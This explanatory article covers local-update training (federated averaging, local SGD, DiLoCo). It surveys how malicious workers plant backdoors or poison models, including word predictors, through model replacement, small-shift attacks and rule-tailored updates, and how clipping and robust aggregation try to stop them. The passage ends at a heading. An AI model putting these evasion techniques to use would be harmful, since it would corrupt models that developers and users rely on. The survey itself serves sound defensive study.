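# DiLoCo and local-update training: how it grew out of federated averaging, and what many local steps mean for security

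## Federated averaging and local SGD, 2016 to 2020

Local-update training is a family of methods for training one neural network on several machines that communicate only occasionally. Each participant, or worker, trains its own full copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the change in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to be averaged with the other workers' changes. A worker may be a phone, a single server or a whole cluster. The method became widely known in 2016 as federated averaging, which Google researchers designed for phones. DiLoCo, a later version from 2023, trains language models across distant sites, with hundreds of steps between exchanges.

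Exchanging updates less often reduces traffic, but it also leaves most of the training visible only to the worker doing it. Anyone who accepts work from participants they do not fully trust therefore has to ask whether more steps between exchanges let a dishonest worker do more harm, and whether they make its updates harder to tell from honest ones.

### Averaging at every step

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training data. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a machine draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, scales the move.

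Data-parallel training is the usual way to run SGD on many machines. All k workers start with the same weights. At each step, every worker computes a gradient on its own batch, and a network operation called allreduce adds up the k gradients and gives every worker the total. Every worker then makes the same update with the average gradient, so their weights stay identical.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained an image classifier this way at Facebook in one hour. They used 256 graphics processors with 32 images each, or 8,192 images per step. The model was small by later standards, with about 25 million weights, but at four bytes per number its gradient was still 100 megabytes. The gradient had to cross the network at every step, and they estimated that this required a bandwidth of about 15 gigabits per second. A model with a billion weights has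 a gradient forty times as large.

Exchanging results after every step is manageable inside a data center, but over slow links the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another. Larger batches help because the machines do more computation between exchanges, but Goyal and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly once the batch went much beyond 8,000 images. The remaining option is to exchange results less often.

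### Federated averaging

Phones were the case that forced the issue. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on what people type and photograph without collecting any of it on a server. They assumed an upload speed of one megabyte per second or less, at which a single 100-megabyte gradient takes at least 100 seconds. They also expected phones to take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, a few times a day. Computation, on the other hand, was close to free, since each phone holds little data and has a fairly fast processor. So they let the phones compute more between exchanges. One cycle of federated averaging runs as follows:

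1. The server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current shared weights.
2. Each phone divides its own examples into small batches and takes one SGD step per batch, going through its data one or more times.
3. Each phone sends its final weights to the server. The examples stay on the phone.
4. The server averages the weights it receives, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples. The average becomes the new shared weights.

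Each such cycle is called a round, and H is the number of steps a worker takes in a round. A phone that makes five passes over its 600 examples in batches of 10 has H = 300.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of separately trained networks produces a useful model. They trained two small digit classifiers from different random starting weights, and the average performed badly. When both started from the same random weights and then trained on different examples, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect, since every round begins from shared weights.

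In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 100 simulated workers and ten of them taking part in each round, a baseline with one gradient step per round needed 626 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy. Setting H to 300 cut this to 20 rounds, and raising H to 1,200 cut it only to 18.

Those workers held random samples of the same data. In a harder test, most workers held only two of the ten digits. The baseline took 483 rounds, H = 300 took 229 and H = 1,200 took 173. One setting with H = 5 took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as the baseline. Unequal data did not always hurt. With a language model trained on Shakespeare, where each worker held the lines of one speaking role, rounds fell from 3,906 to 41. For a next-word predictor trained on posts from more than 500,000 social media authors, they fell from 820 to 35. Overall, McMahan and colleagues reported 10 to 100 times fewer rounds.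 They also found that very many local passes could make training stall or diverge on the Shakespeare task.

### The same loop, for speed

Averaging separately trained copies of a model predates 2016. Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik (2019), in *Tighter Theory for Local SGD on Identical and Heterogeneous Data*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Olvi Mangasarian, and speech recognition researchers had used it inside data centers. The mathematics does not involve privacy. The same loop is called local SGD when all workers can draw from the same dataset and the only aim is to reduce time spent on the network.

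Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that local SGD converges for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For a run of T steps on k workers, H, the number of local steps between averages, can grow to the order of √(T/k) while the method still converges as fast per gradient as data-parallel training. With a million steps and 100 workers, that allows an H of about 100, ignoring constants. The proof does not cover the case where workers average only once, at the end, which other researchers had already analyzed under narrower conditions, such as a single pass over the data or a least-squares loss.

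When workers use SGD and average their weights after every step (H = 1), the loop is equivalent to data-parallel training. Each worker starts at the shared weights x and moves to x − ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is its own gradient. Averaging these results gives x minus η times the average gradient, which is the data-parallel step. The equivalence generally fails with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, because each worker rescales its gradient using a record of earlier ones before the results are averaged, whereas data-parallel training averages the gradients first.

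*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) rewrote the averaging step in a form that later work adopted. A worker's pseudo-gradient is the shared weights at the start of a round minus the worker's weights at the end. With plain SGD, it equals η times the sum of the H gradients the worker computed during the round. Subtracting the average pseudo-gradient from the shared weights gives the same result as averaging the workers' weights. *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains that the prefix "pseudo" is used because the vector is not computed by differentiating a loss function, though an optimizer can treat it as if it were.

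This notation separates the inner optimizer, which governs each worker's local steps, from the outer optimizer, which applies the averaged pseudo-gradient to the shared weights. Federated averaging uses SGD for both, with an outer learning rate of 1. Other outer optimizers are possible, including ones with momentum, as in DiLoCo. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, place DiLoCo in this family and remark that language-model developers adopted federated methods mainly to scale up and reduce communication, with privacy a lesser concern.

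### Drift

When H exceeds 1, the copies move apart during the local steps. This is called drift, and it has two causes. One is sampling noise, because workers draw different random batches even from identical data. The other is heterogeneity, the literature's term for workers holding different data, which makes their losses lowest at different parameter values.

The effects of noise and differences in data accumulate at different rates. Noise pushes a worker in a new random direction at each step, so much of it cancels, as in a random walk. After H steps, the expected squared distance is about H times that of a single step. A difference in data pushes the worker in the same direction at every step, so the distance grows like H and its square like H².

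A standard bound, which *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) proves, has both parts. At any step of a round, the expected squared distance between one worker's weights and the average of all workers' weights is at most

4Hη²σ² + 18H²η²ζ².

Here σ² is the noise variance, which measures how far a gradient from one batch scatters around the worker's true gradient. The true gradient is the one the worker would get with unlimited samples of its own data. The symbol ζ measures heterogeneity as the largest gap between one worker's true gradient and the average across all workers. The proof assumes convex losses whose gradients change at a rate of at most L, and a learning rate of at most 1/(4L). Neural network losses are not convex, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold for them, but it is still a guide to scaling.

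The split into two parts took time to develop. Stich had bounded the squared drift by 4H²η²G², where G limits the size of the gradients. This bound grows as H² even when all workers have the same data. Khaled and colleagues objected in 2019 that G stays positive for identical data and so cannot measure how much the workers differ. For identical data they proved a bound of (H − 1)η²σ², which is linear in H. It is zero at H = 1 because all workers then compute their gradients at the same weights. Batch noise still makes their updates differ, so the honest spread (how far honest updates lie from their average) is not zero.

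A lemma in *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) has the same pattern. It sums a worker's squared distance from its starting point over the round's H local steps. The noise part of the sum grows like H² and the remainder like H³, so their averages per step grow like H and H², respectively.

Both parts of the standard bound also contain η², so the effect of a larger H depends on whether the learning rate changes too. Raising H tenfold at a fixed learning rate multiplies the noise part by 10 and the data part by 100. If the learning rate is also cut tenfold, the data part stays at its original size and the noise part shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Some proofs, including the one by Reddi and colleagues, require a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/H, so two theorems about "more local steps" may describe quite different training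 runs.

Drift slows convergence even when every worker is honest. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* estimates that, up to constants, the largest H that doesn't slow convergence on strongly heterogeneous data is the square root of the limit for identical data. If identical data would permit 10,000 local steps, heterogeneous data would permit about 100. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) showed that this slowdown remains even if workers use all their data at each step and every worker takes part in every round. Their method gives each worker a running estimate of how its gradient differs from the average gradient, which the worker uses to correct every local step.

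### Two workers and one weight

A model with a single weight x illustrates most of this. Worker A's loss is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and worker B's is ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. Their average loss is lowest at x = 0. The gradients are x − 1 and x + 1, so each differs from their average, x, by 1 at every x, and ζ = 1. The learning rate is 0.1, the shared weight starts at 2, and there is no sampling noise for now.

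Suppose two workers start at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and each takes one local step before averaging (H = 1). Worker A has gradient 1 and moves to 1.9, while worker B has gradient 3 and moves to 1.7, so their average is 1.8. Data-parallel training would also reach 1.8, because it would average the gradients to 2 and take a step of 0.2.

With H = 10, each worker takes ten steps. Each step removes a tenth of the worker's remaining distance to its own low point, so about 35 percent of the starting distance is left after ten steps. Worker A ends at 1.349 and worker B at 0.046, for an average of 0.697.

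| | H = 1 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A's pseudo-gradient | 0.100 | 0.651 |
| Worker B's pseudo-gradient | 0.300 | 1.954 |
| Average pseudo-gradient | 0.200 | 1.303 |
| Honest spread (each worker's distance from the average) | 0.100 | 0.651 |
| Honest spread per local step | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Honest spread relative to the average pseudo-gradient | 50% | 50% |

The spread between the two honest workers' updates is 6.5 times as large per round at H = 10 as at H = 1. Divided by the number of local steps, it is about a third smaller, and relative to the length of the average update, it is unchanged. Depending on the measure, one could cite the same two workers as evidence that local steps scatter honest updates, concentrate them, or do neither.

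The constant 50 percent results from the choice of starting point. If the round starts at x = 0, the spread is again 0.651 at H = 10, but the two pseudo-gradients are −0.651 and +0.651, so their average is zero. Two honest workers then send updates in exactly opposite directions. The same happens at H = 1, with 0.1 in place of 0.651. Close to the end of training, opposite updates therefore need not mean that a worker is malicious.

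The squared spread rises about 42-fold between H = 1 and H = 10, less than the bound's 100-fold, because each worker slows down as it nears its own low point. The bound is also very loose here, allowing a squared distance of 18 at H = 10 when the true value is 0.42.

If every gradient also has sampling noise with variance 1, the noise adds 0.005 to the expected squared spread at H = 1 and 0.023 at H = 10, less than five times as much. The difference in data contributes twice as much as the noise at H = 1 and about eighteen times as much at H = 10. If both workers had the same loss, only the noise would remain, and the typical distance between a worker and the average would be roughly twice as large after ten local steps as after one.

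Ten steps of data-parallel training from x = 2 would also have reached 0.697, so drift did not change the average here, because both losses have the same curvature. If worker B's loss is three times as steep, (3/2)(x + 1)², the minimum of the average loss moves to −0.5. Training with H = 1 settles there, but with H = 10 and the same learning rate it settles near −0.2. As H grows further, it settles closer to 0, midway between the two workers' own minima. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this pull toward the average of the local minima as the mechanism of client drift. Gorbunov, Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Local SGD*, describe basic local methods as having incorrect fixed points, and more rounds do not correct this unless the learning rate also falls.

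### Workers who do not follow the procedure

McMahan and colleagues mentioned workers that send corrupted updates but left them outside the scope of their paper. Later work, such as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024), defines a malicious or "Byzantine" worker as one that may send any vector, whether or not it has done any training. Such a worker may aim to ruin the model for everyone or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, while the model otherwise works normally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and Veit, 2018) gives the example of a word predictor that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. It also points out that the server, by design, cannot see how a worker produced its update. The server receives the final weights but none of the H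 steps that led to them. At H = 1 those weights are only one gradient away from a point the server knows, while at H = 500 there are 499 intermediate points it has never seen.

When the server takes a plain average, the number of local steps, H, doesn't affect how far one malicious worker can move the model. With k workers, its update counts for 1/k of the average, but nothing limits the update's length, so it can move the shared weights anywhere even when H = 1. The number of local steps starts to matter when the server restricts the updates it accepts. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates, such as a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Norm clipping scales down any update whose length exceeds a set limit. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning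 Rate* (2020) describes a server that averages clipped updates and then adds random noise.

How tight such a restriction can be depends on the honest workers. Allouah and colleagues call a rule robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most a fixed multiple of the honest workers' mean squared spread, so the guarantee weakens as honest workers spread out. Clipping similarly depends on the length of honest updates. In the two-worker example, a limit that leaves worker B's first honest update intact must be at least 0.3 at H = 1 and 1.95 at H = 10, so a single round at H = 10 admits a malicious update 6.5 times as long. But training with H = 1 takes ten rounds to cover the same ten local steps, and the malicious updates admitted over those rounds can total 3.0 in length, compared with 1.95 at H = 10.

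## The first attacks on averaged updates, and the first defenses, 2017 to 2021

Research on malicious workers in SGD began with data-parallel training (H = 1). In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single malicious worker can make the plain average equal any vector it chooses. With eight workers, the average is an eighth of the sum of their updates, so a worker that knows the other seven updates can send eight times the average it wants, minus the sum of those seven. The same argument holds for any fixed weighted sum unless the malicious worker's weight is zero, and the server would have to know which worker is malicious to set that weight.

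### Model replacement

A phone in federated averaging doesn't see the other phones' updates. Bagdasaryan and Veit showed in 2018 that, near the end of training, an attacker can still use one phone to swap the shared model for a backdoored one the attacker has trained. This attack is called model replacement.

Suppose eight workers count equally, the shared weights are x and the attacker's model is X. The server adds the average of the eight updates to x. Close to convergence, the seven honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel, so a malicious update of 8(X − x) brings the shared model close to X. If X is about as far from x as an honest worker's model is, that update is about eight times the normal length. Earlier in training, the honest updates still share a direction, and the shared model misses X by an eighth of their sum.

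The factor was 100 in Bagdasaryan and Veit's experiments. They attacked a 2.7-million-weight image classifier and a 10-million-weight word predictor trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. One malicious update in one round gave the shared model almost 100 percent accuracy on the backdoor, with no loss on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest workers kept training, though even one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds. Workers that trained on altered data but otherwise followed the procedure were much less effective at planting the backdoor. On the image task, an attacker with 1 percent of the workers matched a data-poisoning attacker with 20 percent.

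Only the honest workers have to keep to H, the set number of local steps per round. In these experiments, they made two passes over their data per round, while the attacker used a lower learning rate and made six passes on images and ten on text.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems because it assumes a stronger attacker.

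### A limit on length

Model replacement needs a long update, so the obvious defense is norm clipping, which limits the length of each update. If the limit is C, m malicious workers out of k can together move the shared weights by at most mC/k per round, so one attacker among eight can move them by at most C/8. If C is the length of a typical honest update, that attacker needs at least eight rounds to move the model a distance C, and honest training may undo some of that movement.

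Capping how far attackers can move the model does not necessarily limit the damage they do. Bagdasaryan and Veit tested clipping together with added noise, using 1,000 workers per round. Backdoors still worked when 5 percent of the workers were malicious, which corresponds to a cap of C/20. For five of the ten trigger sentences, the backdoored model lay beyond a limit of 15, so clipping made some backdoors harder to plant than others. But limits low enough to stop the attack completely also made the model lose much of its accuracy on ordinary text.

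### Rules that replace the average

Other defenses replace the average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two alternatives, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which treat each of the model's weights separately.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. For each update, a server that expects up to f malicious workers among k adds up the squared distances to the k − f − 2 nearest other updates. It then applies only the update with the smallest total.

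In an example with five workers and one weight, four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth worker is malicious. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five values.

| Rule | Result if the fifth worker sends 50 | Result if it sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.84 | 1.02 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |

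The value 50 throws the plain average far off but barely affects the other rules. When the malicious worker instead repeats the lowest honest value, 0.9, the plain average has the smallest error, at 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the median and trimmed mean and 0.15 for Krum. Krum does worst because two workers now agree exactly on 0.9, so it selects that value even though it lies at the edge of the honest range. The errors in the last column are proportional to the spread of the honest values.

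All three robust rules assume that honest updates cluster around the right answer, so an update far from the others is suspect. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues required that k exceed 2f + 2, that honest workers draw from the same distribution, and that the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient stay below a certain fraction of the true gradient's length. With eight workers, one of them malicious, their formula puts that fraction at about 23 percent. Larger batches make this last condition easier to meet. It gets harder late in training, because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum but the batch noise may not.

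Yin and colleagues bounded the error of the trained model instead. If each of k workers holds n examples and a fraction α of the workers are malicious, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

α/√n + 1/√(nk),

leaving out logarithmic factors. This holds for strongly convex losses, and no method can do better by more than such factors. The standard deviation of one honest worker's gradient shrinks like 1/√n, so malicious workers cost the model their share of the workforce times one honest standard deviation. The bound also assumes that extreme gradient values are rare. Under weaker assumptions, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both coordinate-wise rules is worse than the best achievable by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. For a model with a million weights that factor is 1,000.

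Discarding outliers can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and Veit found that median aggregation lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent with no malicious workers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a digit classifier on data where each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum or a median, accuracy stopped at 75 percent, the combined share of the two most common digits. Gradients from the rarer digits always looked like outliers, so the model never learned those digits. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

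### Honest spread as cover

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, targeted the clustering assumption. Earlier defenses looked for large deviations, on the assumption that an attacker needs them to do harm. In their attack, the malicious workers all deviate in the same direction by a small amount, measured in standard deviations of the honest workers' values.

A shift of one standard deviation in every weight puts a malicious update about as far from the honest average as a typical honest update, so the server can't tell them apart by their distance from that average. But honest deviations are random and mostly cancel when the server combines the updates, while the malicious ones add up. The malicious workers didn't need to see anyone else's updates. All workers drew from the same data, so the malicious ones could estimate the honest spread from their own updates.

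Baruch and colleagues first tested how much harm such shifts can do by applying them to every worker and combining the results with a plain average. On handwritten digits, a shift of one standard deviation cut accuracy from 96.1 percent to 82.4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a shift of half a standard deviation cut it from 59.6 percent to 28.4, and a shift of one cut it to 20.9.

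The main experiments used 51 workers. On CIFAR-10, with about a fifth of the workers malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, the plain average lost 28 percent of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45 percent and Krum 66 percent. Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean of the updates it selects, lost 52 percent. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5 percent of the workers were malicious. The rules rank in the same order as in the last column of the table above, again because the plain average dilutes a small shift across all the workers, while Krum can select a single shifted update and apply the full shift.

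They also used 12 malicious workers and smaller shifts to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 7.3 percent of test images under the plain average, 80.7 percent under the trimmed mean and 95.1 percent under Krum. The plain average is still unsafe, because larger shifts raised the backdoor's success under it to 100 percent on digits, and it remains vulnerable to model replacement.

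Baruch and colleagues attributed the gap between the two datasets to how much honest workers disagree. Honest workers training on easy digits soon agree on a direction, which leaves a malicious worker little room to shift the average, but they disagree more on photographs, which leaves more room. The harm that an aggregation rule can miss is therefore measured in standard deviations of the honest updates, and it changes with anything that affects their spread, including batch size and the number of local steps, H.

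### Attacks on a known rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) studied how much damage an attacker can do when it knows which rule the server uses to combine updates. Their experiments used 100 workers with differing data, 20 of them malicious. By default, each worker took one local step per round. In every round, the malicious workers chose updates that would push the shared weights in the direction opposite to honest training, as far as the rule allowed.

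| Rule | Error with no attack | Error if the attacker knows only its own workers' data | Error if it knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

These figures are for a small neural network on handwritten digits. Random noise from the same 20 workers had almost no effect, so a defense that passes a test against random faults may still fail against a deliberate attack. Fang and colleagues note that their results are consistent with the proofs for the trimmed mean and the median. The proofs establish how the error scales but leave out constant factors, which in practice can determine whether a model is usable.

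They also tried having the server test each update on a small validation set and reject those that raised the loss most. This worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not against those designed for Krum. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later recommended keeping the aggregation rule secret and drawing a new one at random each round. The attacker then can't tailor its updates to the rule, and the expected harm falls from the worst case to an average over the rules. The bound for each rule still grows with the spread among honest updates.

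The percentages in these early papers are mostly of historical interest. The networks whose sizes they report had about 80,000 to 10 million weights, and most classified small images. The results don't show how a language model with billions of weights would respond to a shift of one standard deviation. The arithmetic of caps and averages, however, doesn't depend on model size.

### Does norm clipping stop backdoors?

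Two papers reached opposite conclusions a few months apart. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 taking part in each round. Each worker made five passes over roughly 100 images in batches of 20, so H was about 25 local steps. The backdoor made the model classify certain people's sevens as ones, and one malicious worker took part in every round.

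In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2. Sun and colleagues tried clipping updates to maximum lengths of 3, 5 and 10, and assumed that the attacker knew the limit and used all of it. After averaging across 30 workers, the attacker could move the model by 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 per round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on normal accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it on its own, but worked much better when the server also added a little random noise. They concluded that clipping considerably limits the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that an attacker who can plan over several rounds might do better.

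Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with edge-case backdoors, which respond to natural but rare inputs. One such backdoor makes an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of Southwest planes, so only the attacker trained on them. Ten of the 200 workers took part in each round, and the attacker was among them once every ten rounds. An attacker that kept its updates within the server's limit got the backdoor past clipping, Krum, a geometric median and added noise. When the attacker took part less often, the attack took longer but still worked if training went on long enough.

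Differences in the honest workers' data can explain the two results. Sun and colleagues gave some honest workers correctly labeled examples of the targeted digits, and those workers kept correcting the model. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, no honest workers corrected it, so small contributions could accumulate over the rounds. When they gave honest workers half of the Southwest pictures with the right label, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. Clipping therefore slows a backdoor, but whether it slows it enough depends on whether honest training counteracts it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested the clipping defense on text and found it only partly effective. Backdoors on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time with a limit of 10, and one on Twitter posts worked 43 percent of the time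 with a limit of 15.

Wang and colleagues also gave correctly labeled images of Southwest planes to ten honest workers, and Krum never selected any of those workers' updates. A rule based on distance can't distinguish an honest worker with unusual data from a malicious one, so a stricter rule excludes both. Adding noise had a similar drawback, because it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images.

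### Why the server needs a memory

Apart from the validation test, all of these defenses look at the current round and then forget it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that this is a weakness in itself. Their theorem covers any rule whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in every round, which includes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For each such rule there is a training problem, even a strongly convex one, on which the error never falls below the order of

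δσ²/μ,

where δ is the fraction of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of an honest worker's gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. More rounds don't reduce it.

Two training runs can look the same in any single round but need different treatment from the server. In one, a tenth of the workers are dishonest and always push the model in a particular direction. In the other, every worker is honest, but each pushes in that direction a tenth of the time because a tenth of the data does. The server should ignore those updates in the first run and learn from them in the second. It can tell the runs apart only from a record of which worker sent each update across rounds.

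Their remedy is to average each worker's updates over time before comparing workers. Every worker keeps a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum, and sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is its new gradient and β is a number slightly below 1. With β = 0.9, the result averages roughly the last ten gradients. An honest worker's noise is independent from one round to the next, so its variance falls to about a tenth and its standard deviation to about a third. A bias that points the same way in every round doesn't shrink at all. A shift of one honest standard deviation, which Baruch and colleagues had shown to be invisible, becomes a shift of about three. With β = 0.99 it becomes about ten.

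The server then uses a robust rule to combine the running averages. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping, which measures each worker's message from the previous round's result instead of from zero. It shortens any difference longer than a set limit, averages the clipped differences and adds them to the previous result. The previous result is usually near the honest average, so the limit can be tight without clipping honest messages.

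With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls at the rate

√((σ²/T)(1/k + δ)),

constants aside. It approaches zero as training continues, whereas a rule without memory can get stuck. With 25 workers, two of them malicious, the term in the second bracket is 0.12, compared with 0.04 if all were honest, so reaching the same accuracy takes about three times as many rounds. The proof for centered clipping allows at most 10 percent malicious workers, and the constant in its error bound is 4,000, which the paper makes no attempt to improve. The experiments give a better idea of how it works in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, between 5 and 11 of them malicious, momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping usually came out best. Against the small-shift attack it came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker.

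The guarantee holds only if the same workers are malicious throughout training. If the malicious set can change every round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is far easier with a few known computing clusters than with millions of phones that each take part occasionally. The proof also assumes that all workers draw from the same data, and it shows only that training converges, so the model could still contain a backdoor.

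*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that circumvents centered clipping by using the reference point, which the server sends to all workers. The paper also relays an argument, relevant to DiLoCo, that momentum doesn't give the same protection when the server applies it after combining the updates. By then the malicious contribution is already part of the total, and averaging over time carries it forward with the rest.

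### Fewer and longer rounds

In Karimireddy and colleagues' setup, workers send a message after every gradient. Their defense relies on the spread among honest workers' updates and on the number of rounds, and a larger H changes both. In a run of 100,000 steps with H = 1, the server receives 100,000 updates from each worker. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 averages about 100 of them, which covers a thousandth of the run. With H = 500, the server receives only 200 updates from each worker, so the same average covers half the run. A bias that takes 100 rounds to become visible will have affected the model for 50,000 steps by then.

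On the other hand, each update at H = 500 sums 500 gradients. If the noise is independent and the gradient changes little during the round, the sum's useful part is 500 times that of a single gradient and its noise only about 22 times, so the updates of honest workers with identical data should differ much less relative to their length. Local training would then average out some of the noise that momentum is meant to reduce, before the server receives any updates. Differences in data don't average out this way because they persist from round to round. A patient attacker's bias also persists, so a longer record of updates doesn't help the server tell the two apart.

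Whether a larger H helps the attacker therefore depends on how fast the spread among honest updates grows compared with the useful part of the update, and on whether the remaining rounds are enough to expose a persistent bias. From 2020 onward, researchers derived error bounds that include H and reached opposite conclusions.

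## Do more local steps help the attacker? Two opposite theoretical answers, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, Deepesh Data and Suhas Diggavi of the University of California, Los Angeles derived an error bound for training with malicious workers that grows in proportion to H, the number of local steps. In 2024, Allouah and colleagues derived one that falls as H grows. In both, the error is the average squared length of the gradient during training. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so if part of the error remains no matter how many rounds training runs, training may stall short of a minimum.

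Here σ² is the gradient noise and ζ measures differences in the honest workers' data. Leaving out constants and the share of malicious workers, the lasting error is of the order H(σ² + ζ²) in the 2020 bound and σ²/H + ζ² in the 2024 bound. For σ = 10 and ζ = 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| H | 2020 bound | 2024 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 25 | 2,525 | 5 |
| 500 | 50,500 | 1.2 |

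### The bound that grows

In *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, Data and Diggavi (2020) combined local steps with protection against malicious workers. They believed they were the first to do so, but as they finished, they found one earlier analysis, which relied on stronger assumptions. In their method, each participating worker runs H steps of SGD per round. The server divides the worker's weight change by the learning rate to recover the sum of its H gradients, then passes all the sums through an outlier filter that Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant published in 2018.

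The filter finds the directions in which the updates scatter most. If they scatter more than honest updates should, it gives less weight to the updates that contribute most to the scatter, discards any whose weight falls below a half, and checks again. Once the scatter is acceptable, it averages the remaining updates. To set the acceptable level, the server needs a figure for how much honest updates scatter, and in this analysis that figure grows with H.

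The guarantee holds if fewer than a quarter of the workers in a round are malicious. According to Allouah and colleagues, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021 allowed just under a third.

Data and Diggavi's earlier paper, *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020), used the same filter at H = 1. There, larger batches reduce the noise part of the lasting error but not the part of order ζ². Local steps multiply both parts by H.

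This factor may not measure what attackers can do. Some of the terms that grow with H don't contain the share of malicious workers, so they would remain even if that share were almost zero. Yet honest local SGD has no lasting error that grows this way when the learning rate shrinks with H, as it does in this theorem.

The theorem also guarantees little for small groups of workers. It holds only with a probability that depends on how many workers take part. With thousands of phones per round, the chance of failure can be tiny, but with eight workers the formula allows a failure probability above 95 percent in a single round. The noise part also contains the number of weights divided by the number of workers, which would be enormous for a language model trained on a few clusters. Both problems disappear if workers compute gradients on all their data at every step, because this removes sampling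 noise.

### The bound that falls

Allouah and colleagues studied ordinary federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. Their theorem covers any rule whose squared error is at most c times the honest workers' mean squared spread, for some fixed number c. The trimmed mean, the median and Krum all qualify. The smaller c is, the better the rule. For the trimmed mean, c is roughly proportional to the share of malicious workers. The lasting error is at most

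165c(σ²/H + 6ζ²).

| | Data and Diggavi | Allouah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | One particular outlier filter | Any rule with a fixed c |
| Malicious workers tolerated in a round | Under a quarter | Under half |
| Differences in data | Limited for every worker | Limited on average over honest workers |
| Smoothness | Average loss only | Every honest worker's loss |
| Inner learning rate | 1/(8LH) | At most 1/(16LH) |

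The smoothness constant L is, as before, the fastest rate at which a gradient can change.

The server in this setting may draw a random sample of workers each round, which adds the risk that malicious workers could by chance make up half of a sample. If the server drew only one worker per round and a tenth of all workers were malicious, the chance of drawing an honest one 100 times in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. With 150 workers, 15 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues calculated that the server must draw at least 26 per round for a 99 percent chance of avoiding a malicious majority throughout 500 rounds. This requirement does not apply if every worker takes part in every round, as a few known clusters could.

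### Where the proofs part ways

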